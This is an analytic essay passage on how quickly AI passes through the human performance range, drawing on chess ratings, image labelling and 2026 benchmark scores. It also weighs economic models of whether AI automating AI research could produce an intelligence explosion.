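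Image labelling is the exception in the table, and its human scores are the least reliable. In AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in ImageNet* (2020), five volunteers labelled pictures from ImageNet, a large photo collection, with five guesses for each picture. Their median error rate was 19 percent. The top of the human range is a single trained annotator, with an error rate of 5.1 percent. A neural network passed the volunteers in 2012 with 15.3 percent errors, and another passed the annotator in 2015 with 4.5 percent. However, AIhub's *Image recognition accuracy* (2024) reported that people still outperformed these systems in real applications, partly because nobody had controlled for how hard the test pictures were.

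Four or five tasks are a small, non-random sample. A commenter on Slate Star Codex pointed out that people hold contests between humans and machines only when both have a chance. Pocket calculators passed everyone at arithmetic so quickly that no one held a championship. A list of famous contests therefore leaves out some of the tasks where machines passed through the human range fastest, and the tasks that machines cannot yet attempt.

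Go also shows that a long passage through the human range can end abruptly. In 1997 the best program beat an 11-year-old who had given it a large head start. As late as September 2015 no program had beaten a professional in an even game, and six months later AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the strongest players in history, by four games to one. In 2017 DeepMind trained a new version, AlphaGo Zero, entirely on games against itself. It started with random moves and within three days surpassed the program that had beaten Lee.

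The best evidence that AI passes through the human range quickly is a Go training run that crossed it in less than a week. But researchers had needed almost fifty years, counting from the first Go program in 1968, to invent that training run and get chips fast enough for it. Whether AI crosses the range in days or decades therefore depends on whether the right method already exists when we start counting.

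### A straight line in chess

Chess has the best long record of AI progress because players have numerical ratings. In the Elo system, a player rated *d* points higher than an opponent has an expected score of 1/(1 + 10^(−*d*/400)), where a win counts as one point and a draw as half. A 100-point lead gives an expected score of 64 percent. Beginners are rated around 800, and the highest rating any person has reached is Magnus Carlsen's 2,882 in 2014.

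The table combines figures from AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (2020) with a 1984 rating from *A closer look at chess scalings (into the past)*. The last column applies the formula to a match against Carlsen at his peak.

| Year | Program | Rating | Expected score against Carlsen |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1957 | Bernstein's program | About 800 | 0.0006% |
| 1984 | Novag Super Constellation | 1,631 | 0.07% |
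| 2006 | Rybka 1.2 | 2,902 | 53% |
| 2020 | Best on the Swedish rating list | 3,558 | 98% |

The 1957 figure comes from a diagram by Hans Moravec that gives no source. The later ones come from a Swedish list that ranks programs mostly by games against each other, so they match the human scale only roughly. The best rating rose by about 58 points a year between 1984 and 2006, and by about 47 a year over the next 14 years. The line shows no break where machines overtook the best human player, and they have kept improving at close to the old pace since.

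Computing power grew far faster than the ratings did. Computer scientist Edward Felten, writing on the blog of Princeton's technology policy centre, CITP, calls the rise in ratings "remarkably linear over more than 30 years". By his figures, computing power grew 60 percent a year over the same decades, or more than a millionfold in 30 years.

The reason is mostly how chess programs work. A traditional program looks ahead through possible moves and replies, and each further move multiplies the number of positions it must check. Good programs skip most of the hopeless lines, which reduces the factor to about six per move by either player. At 60 percent annual growth, computing power takes nearly four years to increase sixfold, so its exponential growth lets programs look one move further ahead about every four years. *Benchmarking an old chess engine on new hardware* attributes 30 to 50 percent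 of the progress in ratings to hardware and the rest to algorithms.

Chess also has several dates for "human level". By 1984, a machine could beat the average player, rated about 1,500. Deep Blue defeated the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in a six-game match in 1997, though a short match does not prove that the machine was stronger overall. The best program's rating passed the best human rating in 2006.

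### Why test scores shoot up

Two recent tests seem to support the vertical line after all. FrontierMath is a set of difficult mathematics problems from Epoch AI. Its hardest part, Tier 4, contains research-level problems, and the best model solved about 5 percent of them in July 2025. *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (QbitAI, 2026) reports that in September 2026 OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6 percent and then solved the last problem that no AI had solved.

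Epoch corrected the test between those dates. Its June 2026 page, *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, reports errors in 42 percent of all FrontierMath problems, and the new Tier 4 has 43 problems instead of 50. A model gets no credit for a correct answer when the answer key is wrong, so the old score was probably too low. But if errors were equally common in Tier 4 and the 2025 model solved the faulty problems as often as the sound ones, its score would rise only from 5 percent to about 9, and nearly all of the improvement would be real.

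ARC-AGI-3 tests whether a system can work out the rules and goals of unfamiliar games by playing them. People solve all of the games. When the ARC Prize Foundation, a non-profit, released the test in March 2026, the best model scored 0.5 percent. Claude Opus 5 reached 30.2 percent in July, and GPT-6 Astra reached 62.7 percent on 3 September, according to the foundation's page *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026).

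A percentage score must stay between 0 and 100, so it has to start and end flat. If a system improves steadily, its score follows an S-curve because of how the test is scored. Suppose the odds of solving a Tier 4 problem (the chance of success divided by the chance of failure) had grown by a constant factor each month between the two measured scores. The odds would then have grown 28-fold every seven months, and the curve would look like this.

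| | Dec 2024 | July 2025 | Feb 2026 | Sept 2026 | April 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score | 0.2% | 5% (measured) | 59% | 97.6% (measured) | 99.9% |

On a percentage graph, the model seems to make no progress for months, then masters the subject within a year and stops improving. On a graph of the logarithm of the odds, the same results form a straight line. Chess shows the same pattern. Computers' expected score against Carlsen stayed near zero for decades, then rose from about 5 percent to 53 percent in the nine years to 2006, while the pace of their rating gains barely changed.

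The ARC-AGI-3 scores show the same effect with real measurements. The odds of success roughly tripled every month both from March to July and from July to September, while the best score rose by about 7 percentage points a month in the first period and 24 a month in the second. Two intervals are too few to establish a trend, but they are consistent with steady improvement that looks like a surge on a percentage scale.

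The crossings were still fast, and 14 months is a very short time for a test that specialists wrote to last. The two climbs were also on opposite sides of the human range. Most people could not solve a single Tier 4 problem, so a model that scored 5 percent was already ahead of nearly everyone. On ARC-AGI-3, the whole rise from 0.5 to 62.7 percent was below the level of ordinary people.

### Above and below people at once

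GPT-6 Astra therefore did better than almost any mathematician on one test and worse than ordinary people on another in the same month. Its ARC-AGI-3 score also depends on the harness, the software that passes information between the model and the game. With a harness that used memory features designed by OpenAI, the same model scored 99.9 percent on the same day. The foundation uses the 62.7 percent score to compare Astra with other models. Both scores are valid, but they measure different things, and only the higher one puts Astra at human level.

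A 2017 Slate Star Codex post suggested that machines seem to spend so long in the human range because they combine superhuman and subhuman abilities. A self-driving car has faster reflexes than any driver but copes worse with ice or animals on the road, so its average performance falls within the range of human drivers. The post described it as surprising that the averages land there so often.

Current systems are at least as uneven, and the gaps are wider:

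- **Research mathematics.** In October 2026 OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*. Few mathematicians have ever written so many papers. Many come with proofs that a computer can check, though OpenAI warns that the others could contain errors.
- **Persuasion.** Hackenburg and colleagues (2026), in *AI systems out-persuade expert humans*, found that AI was more persuasive than champion debaters and raised nearly three times as much in real donations as professional canvassers.
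- **Long projects.** Kirgis and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, gave AI agents the questions behind two unpublished research papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the papers' original authors rejected both results. OpenAI's agents still fail at most research tasks that take a person four to eight hours.

No single position on a scale of intelligence describes such a system. *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* finds the same problem in the three-stage story. Kurzweil described narrow AI as performing its function "at human levels or better", yet it ranks below people on the usual scale because it can do so few things. Its rank therefore reflects how many tasks it can do, while the rest of the scale is supposed to show how well a system does them.

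### What to draw instead of a line

AI took 49 years to pass through the human range in chess and three years in image labelling, two tasks with clear scores. A system that starts with the right training method could cross the range on such a task in days. AI in general has no single date or period for the crossing, because machines pass the top of the human range at some tasks before they reach the bottom of it at others.

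*Clarifying and predicting AGI* proposes replacing the single threshold with a scale based on how long experts get for each task. A "one-minute AGI" would beat most experts at most intellectual tasks when the experts have a minute for each, and later systems would do the same against experts with an hour, a day or a month. Like METR's time horizon, this scale gives a series of dates for reaching human level instead of one. But "most tasks" still combines work as different as mathematics and plumbing estimates, so a system can pass the one-hour mark while failing badly at some jobs that take ten minutes.

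Yudkowsky conceded in 2025 that he had underestimated how long AI would take to go from seeming like a village idiot to seeming like Einstein, but added that it was still less than 7 percent of AI's 75-year history, or about five years. Some defenders of his scale blame the training method. Language models first learn by imitating text, and the best experts' writing is harder to collect in bulk than ordinary people's, so progress slows once a model writes about as well as its sources. A system that learned by playing against itself, as AlphaGo Zero did, might not slow down there. But most human work lacks the exact rules and clear winner that Go has.

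A more accurate version of the popular graph would show the human range as a band instead of a single line. If the chart covered a century in 10 centimetres, a five-to-eight-year passage through the band would take up 5 to 8 millimetres, so the curve would still look steep. The graph would also have several curves for AI instead of one, with some far above the band while others were still below it.

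Urban suggests that machines might improve very quickly as soon as they reach human level, but that graph has no obvious point at which they reach it. If they reach it when they first beat the best people at an intellectual task, they did so several decades ago. If they reach it only when they beat the best people at every such task, they will by then be far better than people at most of them, so much of the progress to superintelligence will already have happened.

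## Would AI that does AI research make the curve vertical?

The measured trends rise steadily on a suitable scale, some with a single bend. The vertical line in popular accounts comes instead from a feedback loop in which AI improves itself, each round faster than the last.

The mathematician Irving John Good, who had worked with Alan Turing on wartime codebreaking, made this argument in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so such a machine could design even better ones. Good concluded that there would "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion.

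His reasoning shows that machines would keep getting better, but that isn't enough for an explosion. Suppose the first machine scores 1 on some scale, the second scores 1.5, and each later machine adds half as much as the one before. The next scores would be 1.75 and 1.875, and no machine would ever reach 2, even though each one designed a better one. An explosion needs improvements that stay large enough and come quickly enough.

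Good also started from a machine that already far surpasses everyone, so his argument doesn't cover the transition from human level to that point. On Wait But Why, Urban writes that this transition might take only hours. He cites a 2013 survey in which the median expert gave even a two-year transition only a 10 percent chance. Urban calls two years "almost-immediate", but at about 17,500 hours it is much slower than the transition he describes.

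In August 2025 METR asked forecasters about something easier to measure, whether effective compute, the quantity on Aschenbrenner's chart, would be growing three times as fast by 2029. The median expert gave this a 20 percent chance, and superforecasters, people with an unusually accurate forecasting record, gave it 8 percent. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) compares these answers with Jack Clark's bolder forecast of a 60 percent chance that by the end of 2028 an AI system could build its own successor unaided. Clark's forecast and the METR answers can both be reasonable, because AI could do all the research without making progress three times as fast.

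### When the loop speeds itself up

Economists analyse the loop with a model that they first used for research in general. Let *A* be the efficiency of AI software, meaning how much work of a given quality a fixed stock of chips can do, and let *R* be the total research input. The model is

growth rate of *A* = *c* × *R*^*a* × *A*^(−*b*),

where *c* is a constant. The exponent *a* measures how much extra research helps. If it is 1, twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast, and if it is below 1, they partly duplicate one another's work. The exponent *b* measures how quickly good ideas run out. Each doubling of efficiency divides the growth rate by 2^*b* unless research input rises to compensate.

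While people do the research, *R* grows as companies hire. Efficiency grows at a steady rate only if *a* times the growth rate of *R* equals *b* times the growth rate of *A*. Efficiency then doubles *a*/*b* times for every doubling of research input. This ratio, *r*, is called the returns to research.

Suppose AI does all the research on a fixed stock of chips. When software becomes twice as efficient, the same chips run twice as many AI researchers, so *R* rises in proportion to *A*, and the growth rate is proportional to *A*^(*a*−*b*). If *r* is above 1, each doubling comes sooner than the last, and growth is hyperbolic. If *r* is exactly 1, growth is exponential, as in Kurzweil's basic model, which sets both *a* and *b* to 1. If *r* is below 1, progress slows even though AI does all the research.

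The table takes *a* as 1 and assumes that the first doubling takes three months.

| *r* | Each doubling, compared with the last | Tenth doubling takes | Ten doublings take | Infinity arrives after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 19% longer | 14 months | 74 months | Never |
| 1 | Same length | 3 months | 30 months | Never |
| 1.2 | 11% shorter | 1 month | 19 months | 27 months |
| 1.9 | 28% shorter | 5 days | 10 months | 11 months |

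Ten doublings multiply efficiency about a thousandfold. Cunningham and colleagues use an estimate that implies a gain of about 4.5 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index for each doubling of effective compute. Ten doublings would therefore add about 45 points, slightly more than the gain from GPT-4 to GPT-6 Astra. AI companies took three and a half years to make that gain, using more chips every year. At an *r* of 1.2, the loop would make it in 19 months with no new chips.

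The vertical axis in this model is efficiency, whereas Urban's is intelligence. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, points out that the same equation describes an "efficiency explosion" or a "labour explosion", since better software gives more AI researchers of the same quality. He regards it as something of a lower bound, because AI could also use its research to make itself smarter. But he says that nobody has yet properly modelled an actual intelligence explosion.

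Research input may also jump when AI takes over from people, which matters whatever the value of *r*. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) estimates that OpenAI has enough computing power to generate about 10 trillion tokens, or fragments of text, a day. A model uses roughly 500,000 tokens on a task that takes a researcher a day, so this is the equivalent of 20 million researchers, compared with the thousands AI companies now employ. The estimate could be ten times too high or too low.

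Even a much smaller jump would have large effects. Suppose research input rises tenfold on the day AI takes over research, and *r* is only 0.8. The first doubling then takes nine days instead of three months, and each later one takes 19 percent longer than the one before. After 14 months the pace has fallen back to one doubling every three months, but software has improved as much as it would have in 40 months at that pace. This temporary surge would look steep on any chart. The rise would be gentler if AI took over research a little at a time, as it has so far.

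### How quickly good ideas run out

In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), Nicholas Bloom and colleagues found that research effort had risen while its productivity had fallen across many industries and products. In chips, for example, keeping Moore's Law going took more than 18 times as many researchers as it had in the early 1970s. *From Grind to Grasp* (2026) explains that progress can still speed up if the number of people working in parallel and the tools for sharing results grow faster than the difficulty of the research.

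*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) uses an *a* of 0.75 and a *b* of 2.4 for the whole economy, which makes *r* about 0.3. If AI software had the same returns, each doubling would take about three times as long as the last, and the loop would die out almost at once. MacAskill and Moorhouse still expect AI to bring a century of technical progress in less than a decade, because they expect AI research effort to grow about 25-fold a year, partly from additional chips. That forecast requires spending on chips to keep growing, but doesn't require the software loop to sustain itself.

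The returns in AI software seem to be higher. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (Ho and Whitfill, 2025) estimates *r* for three subfields of AI research, measuring research input by the number of people who had published papers in each. The central estimates lie between 1.2 and 1.9. The 90 percent intervals are 0.7 to 2.1, 0.4 to 2.7 and 1.1 to 3.2, so the data for two of the three subfields are compatible with a loop that fades. The paper also argues that the whole debate rests on less reliable data than most people realise.

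Earlier studies by Ege Erdil and colleagues (2024) and by Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson (2025) similarly found that past software progress would not have sustained an acceleration without an additional feedback loop. Eth and Davidson argued that automating the research with AI could provide that loop and overcome diminishing returns.

Chan and colleagues average the middle estimates for the three subfields, which gives an *a* of 1.40 and a *b* of 1.01, so each doubling takes about 76 percent as long as the last. They assume the first doubling takes 4.5 months. After nine doublings, or about 17 months, progress is more than ten times as fast as at the start, and a year's worth of progress at today's pace takes about five weeks. The formula reaches infinity less than two months later. They acknowledge that the model breaks down there, since some problems have to be solved in sequence and chips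 can run only so fast. Economists have tested models of this kind on growth of a few percent a year, whereas here software is already more than doubling every year before the loop begins.

There are good reasons to think the estimates of *r* are too high. The data come from years when computing for AI grew very quickly, and some algorithms, such as the transformer behind current language models, give large gains only when training uses a lot of computing. If the supply of chips stopped growing, similar research would achieve less. AI researchers have also already made some easy improvements that can't be repeated. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) cites removing duplicated text from training data and correcting the balance between a model's size and the amount of data it learns from.

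Other omissions have the opposite effect. Most estimates cover only pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text, and leave out gains from later training and from giving models better tools. The assumption that *R* rises in proportion to *A* also leaves out the possibility that a smarter AI researcher may be worth more than any number of mediocre ones.

### Experiments, data and time

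AI researchers need computers because they test ideas by training models. Epoch AI estimates that in 2024 OpenAI used about 90 percent of its research computing on experiments and 10 percent on the final training runs of its products. If AI multiplied the number of researchers a thousandfold while the number of chips stayed the same, most of them might have to wait to run their experiments.

How much this matters depends on how well thinking can replace experiments. Economists often combine two inputs, here research labour *L* and computing for experiments *K*, with the formula

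*F* = (½*L*^ρ + ½*K*^ρ)^(1/ρ).

When ρ is negative, each input limits how much the other can speed up progress. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* considers a ρ of −0.2. With the equal weights used here, progress is then 2.8 times as fast with ten times the labour, 10 times as fast with a thousand times the labour, and 24 times as fast with a million times the labour. The limit with unlimited labour is 2^5, or 32 times, close to Forethought's figure of about 30. If ρ were −0.5, the limit would be 4 times, and if it were −0.1, about 1,000 times. Epoch's researchers say that no good estimate of ρ exists for AI research.

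At the limit of 30 times the current pace, a year's progress would take 12 days, and the curve would look vertical while that pace lasted. But with the number of experiments fixed and ideas getting harder to find, the pace would then begin to fall.

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure how far labour can replace computing, using data on four AI companies from 2014 to 2024. Their results suggest that labour can replace computing easily if the model counts total computing for experiments, but hardly at all if it counts experiments relative to the size of the largest training runs. Which result is right depends on whether a small experiment can show what will work in a large model.

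If more efficient software halves the computation needed for training, the same chips can run twice as many experiments. But if companies use the savings to train bigger models, and researchers can learn about bigger models only from bigger experiments, researchers can't run more useful experiments than before. Chan and colleagues consider the evidence mixed, since researchers already predict the behaviour of large models from much smaller ones.

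Training the largest models can also take three months or more, so the one-month doublings in the *r* = 1.2 row could not come from training a new large model each time. Companies would have to improve the same model repeatedly after its main training, or find methods that need much less training. No one knows how far either approach can go. Urban's scenario, in which the machine improves itself several times in an afternoon, needs one of them to work without any long training runs.

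A shortage of data may matter more outside AI research than in it. On current trends, the supply of text on the internet will grow too slowly to support even today's pace of progress after 2028. Reinforcement learning avoids this limit in mathematics, programming and much AI research, because a program can check the results. It is harder to use in biology, where results often have to come from laboratory experiments or patients.

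Finally, some tasks may resist automation. Suppose training a model involves two processes of equal cost, and AI makes one of them free. The total cost halves, but AI can't reduce it further until it improves the other process. Cunningham and colleagues call the result a growth spurt. According to *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, long-run growth in research capacity is limited by either the gain from more effective computing or the rate at which human-only tasks shrink as a share of research, whichever is smaller. A company with very efficient AI researchers could therefore still be limited by how fast it finds ways to do without its human ones.

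### Felten's logarithm

Edward Felten gives a different reason to doubt the explosion in his posts for Princeton CITP. He starts from computer chess, where computing power grew exponentially while ratings rose in a straight line. If designing machines is like chess, he argues, a machine's performance as a designer rises only with the logarithm of its intelligence. Intelligence then grows at a rate proportional to its own logarithm, and after time *T* it is roughly proportional to *T* log *T*. From *T* = 100 to *T* = 1,000, *T* log *T* grows 15-fold, while a straight line through zero grows tenfold. Felten, who has studied how much computation different problems require, finds this very plausible but does not claim to have shown it.

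The record of AI software fits the assumption badly. According to Cunningham and colleagues, the training time needed to match GPT-2 fell 700-fold in the seven years to 2026, or about 2.5-fold a year. Research effort also grew by a large factor each year. If each year's absolute gain had risen only with the logarithm of that effort, software that improved 2.5-fold in the first year could have improved at most about 77-fold in seven. The record covers research by people rather than machines, but it is the only long one available.

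The result also depends on whether the logarithm of the number of researchers determines the amount of technology added each year or technology's growth rate. Felten's version uses the amount added each year, and it barely outpaces a straight line. In a footnote to *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse try a version that uses the growth rate. If the number of AI researchers is then proportional to the level of technology, the logarithm of technology grows exponentially, and technology itself follows a double exponential, like Kurzweil's fitted curve.

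The chess comparison fits Epoch's index well. Each doubling of effective compute adds about the same number of points, just as more computing power added rating points in chess. But a straight line on the index doesn't rule out an explosion, because each extra point could multiply the amount of research the AI can do, and the outcome depends on the size of that multiplier. Felten is right that Good was wrong to write "unquestionably", and that those who predict an explosion need to show why machine design would have strong enough returns.

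### What AI contributed in 2026

Cunningham and colleagues turn this multiplication into a threshold. They multiply three numbers, and the loop sustains an acceleration only if the product is above 1:

- the returns to research, which they put at about 1 because both software efficiency and research input roughly tripled each year
- the response of AI ability to efficiency, at 6.5 index points for each unit of the natural logarithm of efficiency
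- the share by which research effort rises when models gain one index point, which nobody has measured directly

The third number therefore has to exceed 1/6.5, or about 15 percent per point. To estimate its actual value, the researchers compare Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from February 2025, with Claude Opus 4.8, which scores 16 points higher. At the start of that period, AI gave engineers no proven speed-up. In a later survey, Anthropic's engineers estimated that Claude made them about four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is 9 percent per point, below the 15 percent needed. The researchers think the engineers' estimate is probably too high, and they conclude that the loop is "not currently strong enough" to sustain an acceleration.

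The single figure makes the threshold look much more certain than it is. The same paper lists four estimates of how fast software efficiency grows, and each gives a different threshold if research input still triples every year.

| Growth in software efficiency per year | What the estimate covers | Returns to research | Threshold per index point |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5 times | Pretraining at the largest scale | 0.8 | 18% |
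| 3 times | Pretraining | 1.0 | 15% |
| 3.5 times | All of model development | 1.1 | 13% |
| 10 times | All of model development | 2.1 | 7% |

With the last estimate, a gain of 9 percent a point would be enough, but the gain implied by a more cautious estimate of AI's help would not. In a METR survey, technical workers reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times, which amounts to 2 to 4 percent a point. Even the 4-fold figure is for tasks that people do, and people account for only part of research spending. In a July note for METR (2026), two of the researchers called the calibration "very loose" and said they could not rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

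AI is doing more of the work at Anthropic, according to the company's figures. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* says its staff went from writing all their own code, to pasting in short pieces from chatbots, to using agents that write whole files. AI wrote over 80 percent of the company's approved code by May 2026. Chan and colleagues report that the share of Anthropic's research that AI completed under only high-level human supervision rose from 1 percent in March to 26 percent in August. Anthropic used its own models to rate this work.

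If AI did 26 percent of the research instantly and the rest went on as before, research would go 1.35 times as fast. At 80 percent it would go 5 times as fast, and at 99 percent, 100 times. The speed-up stays modest until almost all the work is automated and then rises steeply, so a smooth increase in automation could produce a sudden bend in the curve. But the last few percent are likely to be the tasks that are hardest for AI, and companies could also do more of the tasks that AI speeds up.

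The evidence on those harder tasks is uneven. When Anthropic compared its staff's and its models' choices of next step in AI research, Claude Mythos Preview chose better than the staff 64 percent of the time in April 2026, up from 50 percent for models released in 2025. AI has also beaten people who had 8 to 40 hours to solve optimisation problems. But GPT-6 Astra still fails some of OpenAI's research debugging tasks that experienced staff complete.

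The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* reports a more direct test by METR. It used the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model in the shortest possible time, in which 82 improvements had made training 33 times as fast. METR estimated that each 1 percent gain took people about 16 hours of work, worth about 2,500 dollars, though it called this estimate very uncertain. It then gave each of six AI models up to 10,000 dollars to improve a version that people had already optimised heavily. At the human cost per gain, 10,000 dollars should produce an improvement of about 4 percent. The models made only small contributions. The contest has a clear score and quick feedback, which should suit AI better than most research does, although the easiest gains were gone.

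People draw different conclusions from the same year's evidence. In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that recursive self-improvement "is starting to happen across the industry". Naam's figures suggest otherwise, since OpenAI's agents have improved much more slowly on real research tasks than on benchmarks. Part of the disagreement is about what the term means. According to METR's note, some people use "recursive self-improvement" for any feedback from AI to its own development, others only for feedback strong enough to make growth faster than exponential, and others only for AI that improves itself with no human help. Amodei's statement is easy to accept in the first sense, but Naam's evidence counts against it in the other two.

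Chan and 21 co-authors take a position between Amodei's and Naam's. The group includes Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of deep learning, and staff of OpenAI and Anthropic, who know the work well but whose employers have a stake in the outcome. They agree with Cunningham and colleagues that AI's help has not yet reached the threshold, but they expect that newer systems are approaching it. They write that AI systems may do most, and possibly all, AI research within a few years.

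The later METR report from inside Anthropic put progress at about twice its earlier pace, but that doesn't settle whether the loop sustains itself. AI companies have also been adding chips and staff, and in the model a one-off increase in research input speeds up progress whether *r* is above or below 1. Stronger evidence would be a pace that kept rising while chips and staff stayed fixed, and no leading company holds them fixed.

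The most useful missing figure is the split of AI companies' research spending among people, experiments and AI systems that do research. OpenAI reported in July that the share of its research computing devoted to AI agents writing code had grown 100-fold in six months. Cunningham and colleagues count this as evidence that AI has become more valuable for research, but it also means that research input may be growing much faster than they assumed. If input grew tenfold a year while efficiency tripled, *r* would be about 0.5. If those rates were swapped, it would be about 2.1. The public figures are compatible with both values, though the feedback loop would fade at 0.5 and explode at 2.1.
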